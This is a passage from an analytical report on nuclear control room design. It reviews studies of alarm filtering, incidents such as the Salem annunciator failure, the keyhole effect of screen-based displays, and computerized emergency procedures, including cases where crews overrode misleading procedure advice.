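Woods pointed out that whether an alarm deserves attention depends on what else is going on. Low pressure in a pipe is a warning sign at full power but normal when the plant is shut down, and an alarm with a fixed setpoint goes off in both cases. A setpoint close to the normal reading gives an earlier warning, but ordinary fluctuations then set off false alarms.

Filtering uses rules to identify alarms that the crew probably does not need. The table lists common rules from the review by O'Hara and colleagues, with hypothetical cases in which an alarm identified by the rule would matter.

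| Rule | Example of an alarm it picks out | When the alarm could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate status from alarms | A message that a pump has started | The crew wants to confirm that safety equipment started after a trip |
| Plant mode | Low pressure during startup | The pressure is low even for a startup |
| Time delay | A reading that crosses its limit for a moment | A loose connection causes repeated brief disturbances |
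| Multiple setpoints | "Level high" when "level very high" is active | The crew wants to know how quickly the level rose |
| Cause and effect | "Flow low" after "pump tripped" | The flow is also low for another reason |
| Relative importance | A minor turbine alarm during a reactor emergency | The alarm is the first sign of a separate fault |

The cause-and-effect rule can hide a problem even when its logic is sound. Suppose pump A trips, and the system displays "pump A tripped" but hides "flow low" because a stopped pump causes low flow. The operator starts pump B, but somebody has left the valve beyond it closed, so no water moves. Without filtering, the low-flow alarm would stay lit and show that starting pump B had not worked. With filtering, the rule still hides the alarm because pump A is still stopped. The operator sees that pump B is running and may move on to the next task. The designers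 could have prevented this by making the rule depend on both pumps, but only if they had thought of the closed valve.

The harm from such a mistake depends on what the system does with the alarms that the rules pick out. It can delete them, so that the crew cannot see them at all. It can suppress them, which means hiding them on a page that operators can open. Or it can move them to a low-priority list that stays in view. Deletion leaves the least clutter but relies on the designers having foreseen every situation. Operators can recover a suppressed alarm, but only if they suspect that it exists and take the time to look. A low-priority list avoids that problem but adds some distraction.

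### Earlier experiments on filtering

The first results from Halden were encouraging. Marshall (1982) showed students fixed displays of alarms from a simulated reactor, as full or filtered lists, and asked them to identify the disturbance. For some disturbances, the students were more accurate with the filtered lists, though not faster.

Baker and colleagues (1985) then tested seven two-operator crews in twelve simulated scenarios that developed over time. Their filter deleted about half of the alarms. Crews detected 81 percent of early events but only 51 percent of late ones, which came after many alarms had built up. Filtering made little difference to this decline, although reducing it was the filter's main purpose. In one of the three systems, the display changed along with the filter, so the experiment could not cleanly separate their effects. Still, the result casts doubt on the industry's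 usual target of halving the number of alarms. In the trip example, halving the 150 alarms would still leave 75, or nearly two screens of text.

Fujita (1988 and 1989) obtained a better result with an alarm system for Japanese reactors. Nine crews of three experienced operators handled scenarios with one or more failures, using either the full system or a version without its alarm-handling features. The crews identified the initial event no faster with the full system, but they detected a second malfunction significantly sooner in three of four scenarios and took control action sooner in two of four. Fujita concluded that the system made operators less likely to fixate on the initial event. This helps because a second fault is easy to miss among the alarms from the first.

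The Japanese system used rules to sort alarms by importance without hiding any. It lit the tiles red for problems that required action, yellow for cautions and green for status, so operators could concentrate on the red ones. This may partly explain why Fujita found a benefit and Baker and colleagues did not, but the scenarios, the rules and the rest of the control room also differed between the studies.

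EPRI's experiment with fifteen operators also included a screen that suppressed the alarms normally associated with a trip. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms with this screen as with ordinary tiles. This is the most direct evidence that filtering can help people notice unusual alarms. However, one operator objected that the timing of some normal alarms helps a crew understand how a trip is developing.

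### The Halden experiment for the NRC

O'Hara and colleagues set out to separate the effects that earlier studies had mixed together. They brought six crews from the Loviisa plant in Finland to Halden's full-scope simulator, which was based on that plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator and trained on the simulator for at least two days. The operators had roughly ten years of control room experience on average.

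The researchers compared three ways of displaying alarms:

- The tile display used eight screens to show about 1,400 alarms in fixed places.
- The mixed display had tiles for only the most important alarms, and lists for the rest.
- The integrated display combined lists with alarms shown inside diagrams of the plant.

The researchers left out a list-only display because earlier studies had convinced them it was unacceptable. They also compared three levels of filtering. The lighter filter picked out nuisance alarms, such as status messages and momentary signals, and left about half the alarms. The heavier one also picked out redundant alarms and left about a quarter. Either filter could suppress the alarms it picked out or move them to a silent low-priority list.

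Testing every possible combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight:

| Display | No filtering | Lighter filter | Heavier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | Tested | Suppression | Not tested |
| Mixed | Tested | Suppression; low-priority list | Suppression; low-priority list |
| Integrated | Not tested | Suppression | Not tested |

Each crew completed sixteen trials of 30 to 45 minutes, one easier and one harder scenario with each combination, for a total of 96 trials. The scenarios ranged from a turbine trip to a broken steam generator tube. The researchers measured plant performance by comparing five important readings in each scenario with their values under an ideal response. An expert scored the crew's actions. The researchers also paused the simulator three times per scenario to measure situation awareness and workload.

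All the crews detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and none of the alarm designs significantly affected plant performance. The expert's scores did vary with the filtering on the mixed display. Crews averaged 76 with the heavier filter and 68 with the lighter one, but scored about as well with no filter as with the heavier one. If removing alarms had improved their work, the scores should have risen steadily from no filter to the heavier one. O'Hara and colleagues found this pattern puzzling. It may be due to chance, because they ran many statistical tests and used a 10 percent significance threshold, at which about one in ten tests would look significant even if the designs made no difference.

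Some of the smaller effects make sense but need confirmation. Situation awareness was better with suppression than with the low-priority list early in a scenario but worse late in it, perhaps because crews first need a clear view of the main problem and later need the status information that suppression hides. Hiding too many alarms may also raise workload. With the lighter filter, average workload was 37 with suppression and 39 with the low-priority list. With the heavier filter, it was 41 with suppression and 37 with the list. Operators rated their workload higher with the integrated display than with the other displays in the easier scenarios, but this difference shrank in the harder ones.

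Tiles may also become overloaded. Without filtering, the expert tended to score crews higher with the full set of tiles than with the mixed display in easier scenarios, but lower in harder ones. This pattern did not meet even the researchers' lenient threshold, and it did not appear with filtering.

The operators' opinions were much clearer than the measurements. Eight of the twelve ranked the mixed display first, ten preferred the heavier filter, and all twelve ranked no filtering last. Ten preferred suppression to the low-priority list, which they worried might distract them or be mistaken for the main one. They did not want the system to delete alarms, partly because they used some of them to check that a trip was proceeding as expected. Several worried that the heavier filter might remove important information, but they identified no instance of this in any of the sixteen scenarios.

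The operators agreed that lists gave useful detail but took too long to read when many alarms came in. When they became busy, most stopped scrolling through the lists and turned to the tiles or the plant diagrams. One operator considered tiles old-fashioned at the start of the study but by the end preferred them for the most important alarms.

This switching may explain why the designs had so little effect on performance. O'Hara and colleagues argued that all their alarm systems were well designed and that the control room offered plenty of other information, so operators could compensate for the weaknesses of any one display. They rejected the possibility that unsuitable scenarios or poor measures had hidden larger effects. But they had only six crews, and each saw a given combination just twice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. It also does not show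 how crews would manage in a control room with fewer other sources of information, or with only an alarm list.

The study did influence regulation. NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems*, a revision of the regulator's design guidance published the same year, drew on it to support reducing alarms while giving operators access to the suppressed ones. EPRI's 2003 guidance also favored highlighting the unusual alarms after a trip without removing any information. Very few American plants had adopted filtering by then, because of the time and money involved. EPRI warned that new digital systems could worsen the overload by making alarms so easy to add.

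### Salem

When computer-driven alarm tiles fail, the failure can be hard to notice because tiles that have stopped updating look the same as tiles with no new alarms. The tiles at Unit 2 of the Salem plant in New Jersey stopped updating on 13 December 1992, while the reactor was at full power. Earlier that year, the plant had installed a new alarm system that kept the overhead tiles but ran them with software and 35 microprocessors.

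NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) describes how the alarm tiles stopped working. An operator was using a workstation to check the state of the alarm system. A switch was in the wrong position, so the workstation sent its commands over a high-priority link to the computer that recorded alarms and updated the tiles. The operator mistyped a command, but the characters happened to form a valid command on that link, one that required further data. While the computer waited for the data, it sent nothing to the tiles.

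The tiles stayed as they were until an operator noticed the alarm typewriter printing an alarm whose tile had not lit. The crew then restarted the computer and restored the tiles within three minutes. NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Dispatched to Salem Unit 2* (1992), a preliminary notice issued two days later, reported that the failure lasted from 7:45 to 9:26 p.m., or 1 hour and 41 minutes. In later accounts, NRC gave the duration as about 90 minutes.

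The inspection team was more cautious about the cause (NRC, 1993). It considered the wrong keystrokes the most likely explanation, but could not establish who had made them or whether they were deliberate. The system did not indicate that it had failed, and it was designed to prioritize some other tasks over updating the tiles. The plant had not trained operators to check routinely that the system was working and had no procedure for when it failed.

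The failure had no safety consequences, but the team warned that an undetected loss could delay operators' response to a real disturbance or cause errors. In a later simulator demonstration, operators responded well to several events without the overhead tiles. This is reassuring about a known loss, because a crew that knows its tiles have failed can watch the meters more closely, but the Salem crew had no reason to do so for an hour and a half.

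The loss of control room annunciators at Salem was the third that year to bring in a special inspection team, according to the NRC. In October, operators at the Callaway plant in Missouri had also been unaware that all their main annunciators were out of service. The NRC recorded that engineers discovered the outage more than two days later, while reviewing operating data.

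## Screen displays and the work of finding information

A long alarm list is hard to use partly because most of it is off the screen. When a plant replaces its wall panels with workstations, most other readings are also off the screen at any given time. On a panel, each meter has a fixed place, so an operator who wants a reading knows where to look. At a workstation, the operator has to know which page contains the reading, call it up and find the value.

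In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety* (2002), O'Hara, Brown and colleagues used the term "interface management" for actions directed at the interface rather than the plant, such as finding displays, arranging windows and setting the scale of a trend graph. The NRC had commissioned their research because it was concerned that such work might distract operators during a disturbance. Conventional control rooms also require some extra effort, since an operator may have to walk to a distant meter. But Kim Vicente, Randall Mumaw and Emilie Roth (1997), who observed operators in a plant with computer displays, remarked that operators used to monitor mainly with their eyes and now did so with their hands.

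### The keyhole effect

The keyhole effect is the loss of overview when a screen shows only a small part of the available information at a time. Vendors told O'Hara and colleagues that display systems for new plants had several hundred pages, and sometimes thousands. For example, an operator with six screens can see only 0.6 percent of a 1,000-page system at once.

The National Research Council attributed the large number of pages to what Rasmussen called one-sensor/one-display design. Designers often treat a screen like an old panel and give each sensor's reading its own place on one or more pages. Because an operator may use a page for many purposes, designers show the raw readings and leave the operator to combine them. An operator can do this on a wall of meters by looking back and forth, but on a screen must go from page to page while holding earlier values in short-term memory. The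 council cited research in which some operators made poorer use of the available information to change pages less often.

A screen also reduces the chance of noticing something by accident. An operator who walks to the feedwater panel passes other meters and may see one that is out of line. A reading on a page that nobody has opened can drift unnoticed until it sets off an alarm, and operators may miss the alarm too. A consultant told O'Hara and colleagues about a gas-cooled reactor abroad where operators missed high-temperature alarms from two fuel channels in 1984. The control room had no alarm tiles, only text lists of about 24 lines per page, and the messages had apparently scrolled off the screen. Computer scans revealed the problem half an hour later, and the operators shut the reactor down.

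### Comparing four readings

Suppose an operator suspects a leak and wants to compare four readings: the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, the flow of emergency injection, the water level in a steam generator, and the pressure in the containment building around the reactor. Each reading comes from a different plant system. The step counts below are hypothetical.

On the wall, the four meters are split evenly between two panels, so the operator reads two, then walks over to read the others. The workstation has two screens and one page for each system. To reach a page, the operator opens a menu and selects the system, then the page. A minute later, the operator checks all four readings again to see which way they are moving.

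| Steps | Wall panels | Two screens, a page for each system | Two screens, all four readings on one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu selections | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Readings | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total for the first check | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Total for the second check | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The second check takes ten steps in the middle case because two of the pages are still on the screens and the operator has to bring back the other two. More steps do not always take more time, since a menu selection may take one second and a walk across the room may take ten seconds. But the operator at the workstation can see at most two of the four readings at once and has to remember or write down the rest. The operator may also open the wrong page when making a selection.

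The right-hand column shows that a well-chosen page can remove most of the disadvantage. This works only for comparisons that the designers foresaw. Heslinga and Herbert (1995) surveyed designers, managers and operators in eight European countries and heard that operators had trouble finding information on pages organized by plant system, especially in non-routine situations. They recommended adding pages organized around particular tasks.

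### Getting lost

Operators are lost in a display system when they do not know where they are in it, how its pages relate to each other or where to look next. William Elm and Woods described the clearest nuclear case in *Getting Lost* (1985). They tested an initial design for computerizing a plant's emergency procedures. The design used ZOG, a program that stored information as a network of frames linked by menus. Experienced plant operators, writers of the paper procedures and experts on ZOG tried it during an accident scenario in a realistic control room simulator.

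According to the passage that O'Hara and colleagues quote, none of the groups could use the computerized procedures to bring the plant back under control. They could not keep pace with the plant as they worked through the steps, tell where they were in the network or decide where to go next. Some had diagnosed the accident and knew the correct response, but could not find the steps for it. Neither knowledge of the plant nor knowledge of the software prevented the problem, so the most likely cause is how the designers divided the procedures among frames. The trial shows that such a system can fail completely, but it tested only one early design, so it does not show how often others would fail.

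A less drastic version of the problem occurred at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where operators got lost in an upgraded safety parameter display during its development because its navigation methods were inconsistent. They coped by leaving the system and starting again from the top page. The designers then added a "previous" button and a menu of the last six displays.

A designer at a foreign plant with thousands of display pages told O'Hara and colleagues about an operator who was disoriented for about 20 minutes during a simulation. A supervisor came to help, and the two tried to explain the readings without realizing that they were looking at the wrong page. Because they did not know they were lost, they had no reason to ask for help or go back to the top page.

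Schryver (1994) tried to measure how navigating between displays affects mental workload. Six participants retrieved one or two readings from a simple safety parameter display, then rated their workload, effort, confidence and disorientation. Schryver expressed the distance to each page in bits, so a choice among eight menu items, for example, counts as three bits. He concluded that navigating a large display network can add to mental workload. Ratings from six people are not enough to determine how much navigation a crew can manage during an accident.

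### Attention drawn away from the plant

O'Hara and colleagues proposed that interface management can harm operators' main work in two ways. Finding and arranging displays can take attention away from the plant, which they called a resource-limited effect. Busy operators can instead stop retrieving displays and make decisions from what is already on the screens, which they called a data-limited effect. To look for evidence of both, they reviewed the literature, interviewed designers and other specialists, and visited two foreign nuclear plants and an American chemical complex with three plants. They also used two simulator studies that the NRC had sponsored for other purposes.

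Very few studies appear to have measured the loss of attention during realistic work. The most detailed was by Hsu and Shen (1992), who had 30 engineers monitor a simulated factory and decide how to reallocate its resources. One group had overlapping windows on a single screen, another had windows side by side, and a third had two monitors. The group with overlapping windows took the longest on both easy and hard decisions, and its accuracy was about 8 to 12 percent lower. The extra time may simply have been spent handling the windows, but the lower accuracy suggests that handling them also interfered with the engineers' thinking.

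Engineers with two monitors were faster than those with side-by-side windows on the easy decisions but slower on the hard ones, so adding a screen did not always help. These results do not establish how large the effect is in a control room, where operators have years of practice with their displays and work in crews.

Driving studies support the idea that using an interface takes attention away from the main task. Tijerina and colleagues (1995) found that professional truck drivers on a real road kept to their lanes less well while using a text messaging system, a radio or a cell phone. Kantowitz and colleagues (1996) found a similar but smaller effect in a simulator, and suggested that real driving leaves less spare attention. If the same holds for reactor operators, simulator studies may underestimate how much interface work degrades their performance.

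Flexible screens can cause mistakes as well as delay. Moray (1992) described a ship's console with three screens above the engine controls. The port engine's controls were on the left and the starboard engine's were on the right, but any screen could show either engine. During a simulator test, a sailor put the display for a faulty engine on the screen above the other engine's controls, then used those controls to try to shut the faulty engine down. He kept trying for nearly half a minute, then suggested that the simulator had broken. At sea, according to Moray, the ship would have made a high-speed turn under full power. Operators could make the same mistake in a control room that mixes movable displays with fixed switches.

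On-screen controls also add interface work. At the nuclear plant with thousands of pages, to adjust a variable an operator had to retrieve a display, select the variable, open another display for the input, enter it, confirm it and then watch the response, possibly on yet another display. The operator could access and adjust only one variable at a time.

### Making do with what is on the screen

O'Hara and colleagues had expected interface work to distract operators, but they were more surprised by how often operators avoided it. In one of their two simulator studies, the Halden alarm experiment, operators abandoned long alarm lists and were unwilling to give up a trend graph to make room for more alarm information. In the other, five crews whose plant was introducing computerized alarms, displays and procedures chose their trend graphs at the start of a scenario and rarely changed them.

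This habit also appears outside emergencies and outside nuclear plants. Vicente and colleagues found that operators monitoring a plant used few of their displays' capabilities. They picked a few pages that gave a good overview and left them up, partly because they felt that paging through displays interfered with their understanding of the plant. Chemical plant operators did much the same at the start of a shift. Anesthetists with a new, configurable patient monitor arranged the important readings in windows and then left the arrangement alone.

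Designers of large display systems expect operators to call up the pages that suit the task. These operators' behavior suggests that even a good page may be of little use in an emergency if it takes effort to reach. Leaving a few pages up can be a sensible way to save attention, but it becomes dangerous in an event the operator did not prepare for.

Most of this evidence documents the habit without showing that it harms performance. The Halden crews still coped, and the researchers who watched the five crews saw no problems arise when crew members covered one window with another. The clearest example of harm is an incident at one of the chemical plants, where an operator received a series of alarms, apparently dismissed them as nuisance alarms and did not open the displays that would have shown their causes. A serious failure was spreading through the plant, and nobody detected it until the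 next shift. Each console had only four screens, so the operators monitored alarms as group summaries, which O'Hara and colleagues reported as a contributing factor.

More screens might have helped there, but designers have little guidance on how many are enough. In the researchers' experience, designers usually chose the number long before they knew what the screens would have to show, often based on the size of the console. At another of the chemical plants, each console had eight screens and management planned to provide ten, but a senior operator wanted fourteen so that he could keep the key displays up permanently and use the rest for everything else.

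Training alone cannot easily solve both problems. Operators who learn to search more widely will miss less information but spend more attention on the interface, while those who learn to leave the interface alone will save attention but miss more information. Making displays quicker to find reduces both risks.

To judge whether interface work matters for safety, O'Hara and colleagues asked four specialists to assess a hypothetical plant that had replaced its conventional controls with computerized displays, procedures and controls. The specialists thought it likely that interface work could make known types of accident more probable or their consequences worse, but they did not think it likely that it could create new types. They rated the change "likely to be potentially safety significant," which required only one "likely" among seven answers. The rating gives regulators a reason to examine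 such designs, but it does not show that real plants became less safe after installing them.

### Where digital displays helped

Conventional panels can hide information too. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal observed five crews at a Brazilian plant with hard-wired panels (*Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, 2008). During a startup, an auxiliary tank began losing water, which could have tripped the reactor. The tank's level had no alarm tile, and its only indicator in the control room was a strip chart on an auxiliary panel. The crew learned of the leak when a worker elsewhere in the plant noticed it and telephoned.

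The operators at the chemical plants, some of whom had worked with the old panels, did not want them back either. They especially liked plant diagrams that let them point to a component and open its controls. A senior operator said that on a panel without such a diagram, he had to remember which system each control belonged to.

*A Comparison Study of Operator Preference and Performance for Analog Versus Digital* (2019) reports a test in a full-scope simulator. Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory compared a plant's existing turbine controls with a proposed two-screen digital system, and with the same system plus a third screen showing an overview. One crew of three licensed operators started up the turbine with each version. Startup took 42 minutes and 49 seconds with the existing controls, 38 minutes and 24 seconds with the digital system, and 34 minutes and 44 seconds with the overview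 added. The crew had no special training on the new system and used procedures written for the old one.

The crew performed the startups in that order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers doubted this because the operators were already highly proficient at starting the turbine. Their reasoning is strong for the old controls but weaker for the last startup, when the operators were using the digital system for the second time. This makes it less certain that the overview screen produced the full gain of nearly four minutes.

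The crew also reduced the plant's electrical output by 30 percent, both with the old controls and with the digital system. Seven of nine plant readings changed more smoothly with the digital system, and the typical deviation of the electrical output from its trend fell from 33 to 17 megawatts. Much of this benefit probably came from the automation rather than from the screens, because the digital system could carry out a programmed change of load, whereas operators of the old controls had to adjust one setting and then another.

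Ratings of workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly, but a study of only three operators could easily have missed a difference. The researchers did not report error rates. The operators preferred the old controls, which the researchers attributed to familiarity, but complained that starting the turbine with those controls took two people.

These results show that a crew can use a digital system for a planned task without obvious harm, and possibly with benefit. They provide little evidence about the keyhole effect in an emergency, because a startup follows a known sequence and the designers can put the readings it requires on a few pages. A crew facing an unexpected combination of faults may need readings that no designer thought to put together.

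### Visual momentum and overview displays

One response to the keyhole effect is to make it easier to move between pages. Woods took the term visual momentum from film editing, where a well-made cut lets viewers follow the action from one shot to the next. A display system has high visual momentum if an operator who changes pages can immediately see how the new page relates to the last one. Designers can increase visual momentum by keeping landmarks in the same places, letting neighboring pages overlap, or including a small map that marks the current page. Changing from a diagram of one cooling loop to a table of numbers gives low visual momentum because the operator has to work out which row belongs to which pump.

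A study of large spreadsheets suggests why landmarks matter. Watts (1994) found that users added headings, bold lines and spacing to keep their bearings, and copied distant values to one place to compare them without moving around the sheet. They did not use the "Find," "Goto" and "Zoom" commands designed for retrieving information quickly. Such a command can take a person to the right page but leave them unsure what surrounds it. The National Research Council found broad agreement on the value of ideas such as visual momentum, but no definite rules for applying them to a control room.

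Overview displays instead reduce the need to change pages. An overview keeps a few important readings always visible in a fixed place, as the old panels did. The foreign plant with thousands of pages had one on its wall, and O'Hara and colleagues thought it partly compensated for the small view at each workstation. The whole crew can see the same overview, whereas the supervisor may not be able to see a page on one operator's screen.

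The overview in the turbine study showed valve positions, vibration, speed, load, pressures and temperatures, and had no controls. Eye tracking showed that the turbine operator's gaze was more widely spread with the overview than with the two digital screens alone. The researchers suggested that the overview prompted the operator to verify values elsewhere on the boards, which would counteract tunnel vision. However, ratings of situation awareness did not improve, so the wider gaze may not have meant better understanding. The operators liked being able to read the overview from across the room, but they would have chosen different vibration readings, and one indicator was faulty.

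An overview display has room for only a limited number of readings, so the crew still has to search for the details. It also helps only if operators look at it. An instructor at a foreign nuclear plant told O'Hara and colleagues that he could tell which trainees were struggling after a simulated reactor trip because they paged through the display hierarchy instead of looking at the dedicated displays. These trainees had usually become absorbed in the details of one subsystem and lost track of the rest of the plant.

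## Computer-based procedures and crew communication

After a reactor trip, the emergency operating procedure determines which readings the crew needs next. A computer that holds both the procedure and the plant data can show them together, so nobody has to search for each reading. It also changes how the crew talks. With a paper procedure, the supervisor has to ask for each value, so the whole room can follow the procedure by listening. The supervisor doesn't need to ask when the values are already on the screen.

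Utilities had good reasons to replace paper procedures. S. A. Converse noted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995) that about 69 percent of event reports listed problems with procedures as a contributing cause. Crews sometimes have to follow several emergency procedures at once, leaving one to carry out part of another and then finding their place again. Operators complained that the right procedure was hard to find in the manual. Pages they took out to keep at hand could get mixed up or lost.

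### What the computer takes over

*Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000) defines plant procedures as instructions that guide operators in monitoring the plant, making decisions and controlling it. A computer can take over some or all of this work. A step might be to check that cooling system pressure is above a certain value and to start a pump if it isn't.

| Kind of procedure | Finds the pressure | Judges whether it is high enough | Starts the pump |
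|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Operator | Supervisor | Operator |
| Displays text only | Operator | Supervisor | Operator |
| Evaluates steps | Computer | Computer | Operator |
| Acts on the plant | Computer | Computer | Computer, once an operator authorizes it |

Some products fall in between. For example, a procedure can show the pressure beside the step but leave the comparison to the supervisor.

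### Fewer errors but a slower start

Converse tested COPMA-II, a system from the Halden Reactor Project that showed each procedure as text beside a flowchart. COPMA-II could also monitor selected readings and send commands to the plant, but Converse had only two days with each team and trained the operators only in the system's simplest configuration. The experiment therefore mainly tested procedures displayed as text.

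Sixteen licensed operators worked in eight teams of two, with a senior operator reading the procedure and a reactor operator working the controls. They used a one-ninth-scale working model of a plant rather than a full-scope simulator. The model had electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel and freon in place of water, and its control room was about a third of the usual size, with fewer alarms. Each team changed the reactor's power using both paper procedures and COPMA-II. It then handled two accidents, a small leak of cooling water and a broken steam generator tube, using paper procedures for one and COPMA-II for the other.

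In the accidents, the teams made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as with paper, but they took an average of 297.4 seconds to begin responding, compared with 208.5 seconds with paper. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. In the power changes, neither errors nor speed differed significantly, yet the operators rated their own performance at 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper.

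The reduction in errors is less impressive than it looks. Converse counted any departure from the shortest correct sequence of actions as an error, including looking ahead in the procedure. Several operators said they could skip ahead with paper but not with COPMA-II. Looking ahead may help experienced operators perform well, so some of the "errors" that COPMA-II prevented may have been useful. The difference in errors was significant only for the leak, and only three of the eight teams made significantly fewer errors with COPMA-II. For each accident, four teams used paper and the other four used COPMA-II, so differences in skill between the teams may have affected the comparison.

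The delay of nearly a minute and a half may be partly due to COPMA-II's design. Operators said that they had to enlarge the part of the screen showing the current instruction, that the software was slow and that the boxes they had to click were too small. Converse doubted that slow software or small boxes could explain the delay, because they should also have slowed the rest of the response, and overall they did not. However, Converse timed the rest of the response from the crew's first action, so a crew that started late and then worked at the usual pace still finished late.

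Converse argued that when operators are recovering from an accident, errors usually matter more than a slow start, though this depends on how much time the accident allows. The National Research Council called the evidence on electronic procedures mixed. It compared Converse's result with a NASA flight simulator study in which pilots made more mistakes with computer-based checklists than with paper ones.

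### Better performance with less awareness

In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared paper procedures with two kinds of on-screen procedure. The "electronic" procedures were images of the paper pages with links between them. The "computer-based" procedures also displayed the readings and controls that the current step required.

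The participants were 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects, none of whom had operated a plant. They worked alone at a simulator with four screens. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each student handled a broken steam generator tube with each of the three kinds of procedure, in random order. The researchers froze each run once to ask the student about the state of the plant, and the students rated their workload afterward.

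Performance rose and workload fell as the computer did more, but situation awareness also fell. The table gives the average differences from paper procedures, with each difference in standard deviations (a measure of the spread of scores) in brackets. Because each condition had 20 scores, the standard deviation is the published standard error of the difference multiplied by √10. For performance, this is 2.305 × √10, or about 7.3 points, so a gain of 21.9 points is 3.0 standard deviations.

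| Measure | Electronic compared with paper | Computer-based compared with paper |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 6.6 higher (0.9) | 21.9 higher (3.0) |
| Workload | 0.45 lower (0.9) | 1.06 lower (2.2) |
| Situation awareness | 0.05 lower (0.5, not significant) | 0.17 lower (1.5) |

Researchers often call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, so these are very large effects. It is hard to tell what they mean for safety, partly because Qing and colleagues did not explain how they scored performance. The fall in workload may also have little to do with mental effort. When the six parts of the workload rating were analyzed separately, only physical demand differed significantly.

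With the computer-based procedures, the students were worse at noticing the plant's current readings and at predicting what would happen next. Their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly. The researchers suggested that the students looked mainly at the procedure screen and neglected the other three. If so, this is a form of the keyhole effect, made worse because that screen already held everything they needed for the next step.

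A licensed crew might not lose awareness in the same way. Its members know the plant far better than the students did. While one person reads the procedure, others can watch the rest of the control room. Operators who no longer have to read out values should have more time to do this, though they would still need to tell the supervisor what they find.

### The Beznau crews

The Beznau plant in Switzerland has two pressurized water reactors that date from around 1970. In the 1990s its owner modernized the control rooms with an alarm system, plant displays and a procedure system called COMPRO, but kept the conventional panels. Emilie Roth and John O'Hara observed five of the plant's crews in a full-scope simulator in 1997 and reported the results in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002).

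COMPRO evaluated procedure steps but did not operate equipment, so the supervisor still had to tell an operator to start a pump or close a valve. The supervisor's screen showed the current step, whether the plant satisfied it and the readings used to decide this. If it did not, the alternative instructions appeared in the next column. The supervisor clicked on a prompt to move on, and could go to any step of any procedure at any time. The software also monitored conditions that apply throughout a procedure, which a crew using paper has to remember to check.

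The plant's managers used the new equipment to change how the crew divided its work. Immediately after a trip, the supervisor went through the first emergency procedure alone while the operators at the panels watched the new alarm system. If a piece of safety equipment failed to start automatically, the operators could start it without asking the supervisor or reporting what they had done.

Each crew had four to six members and handled a steam line break, a broken steam generator tube, a small leak of cooling water and a loss of all feedwater. Roth and O'Hara also interviewed the crews, the plant's managers and the designers. They did not measure performance or run a controlled comparison with paper procedures. The crews were in their first week of full-scope training on the new alarms and procedures, the software still had known faults, and the instructors had deliberately chosen straightforward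 accidents.

Within those limits, the findings were favorable. The crews handled the accidents, kept pace with the plant and moved easily between procedures. Nobody got lost in the procedures, although operators had in Elm and Woods's trial of computerized procedures. Supervisors said they worked faster and more accurately because COMPRO sorted out the complicated logic of some steps and kept track of their place. Speed was one of the managers' main aims. They wanted crews to finish the first procedure in ten minutes because it is important to equalize the pressure on the two sides of a steam generator tube within 20 minutes after it breaks.

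Roth and O'Hara concluded that the new systems helped the crews and reduced their workload. The operators did not want to go back to the old equipment, although some complained that COMPRO gave them too much to read and made it harder to look ahead. The crews received three systems and a new division of work at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of COMPRO from the effects of better alarms or greater freedom to act.

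### When the procedure was wrong

In three of the scenarios that Roth and O'Hara observed, COMPRO displayed misleading information or called for an inappropriate action. The crew overrode it each time.

The first case came after a steam line break. The crew had to decide whether to stop the emergency injection of cooling water, and one condition for stopping was that a certain reading be "stable or increasing." The reading was falling slightly, but only because the plant was cooling down. COMPRO therefore indicated that the injection should continue, and the crew went around the same loop of steps twice. The shift engineer then concluded from the plant displays and the panels that the crew could safely stop the injection. The supervisor announced the decision, the crew checked again that the plant didn't need the water, and an operator stopped the injection.

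Another crew had a failed sensor that gave a falsely high reading of reactor power. After the reactor tripped, COMPRO determined from this reading that the nuclear reaction had not stopped properly, and offered a switch to the procedure for that emergency. The supervisor clicked the button to switch, possibly thinking that it led to the next step. He later recalled that COMPRO had changed procedures automatically, which it could not do. The crew realized the mistake when the new procedure called for an emergency injection of boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the reaction. The shift engineer had known all along that the reading was false, but hadn't known that the supervisor was in the wrong procedure.

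In the remaining case, COMPRO called for faster cooling, but the operators at the panels objected because the plant was already cooling quickly. The crew discussed it and decided not to increase the rate.

Paper procedures can mislead crews too. A supervisor who read the "stable or increasing" condition literally on paper would also have kept the injection running. In an earlier NRC study, Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis (1994) analyzed 38 simulated emergencies with crews from two plants. They found that crews sometimes had to rely on their own assessment because the procedures did not fully cover the situation.

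A computer can make the problem worse in two ways. Before it can evaluate a step, programmers have to turn a phrase such as "stable or increasing" into an exact rule, and the rule may omit things that an operator would consider. COMPRO avoided this for some steps by highlighting them and leaving the judgment to the supervisor. The other danger is automation bias. A supervisor whose screen already shows a step as satisfied has less reason to look at the readings. The Beznau operators said they did not read through the details behind each verdict, because they assumed the software applied its logic correctly. If they wanted to check COMPRO, they preferred to compare it with other instruments.

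In two of the three cases, someone other than the supervisor recognized the problem. Roth and O'Hara considered this consistent with the idea that supervisors may accept the computer's assessments too easily. But the other crew members also had different information and more time to study it, so they might have caught the problem first even if the supervisor had been just as skeptical.

Not every crew caught such problems. The training instructor told Roth and O'Hara that other crews in the same cooling situation had followed COMPRO and increased the rate, which he considered wrong. The training manager also knew of at least one crew, possibly one of the same ones, that had followed an inappropriate instruction. These accounts show that three successes in three observed cases give too favorable a picture, but they are secondhand and give no totals, so they cannot establish how often crews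 failed to override COMPRO.

### How an average hid the cooling rate

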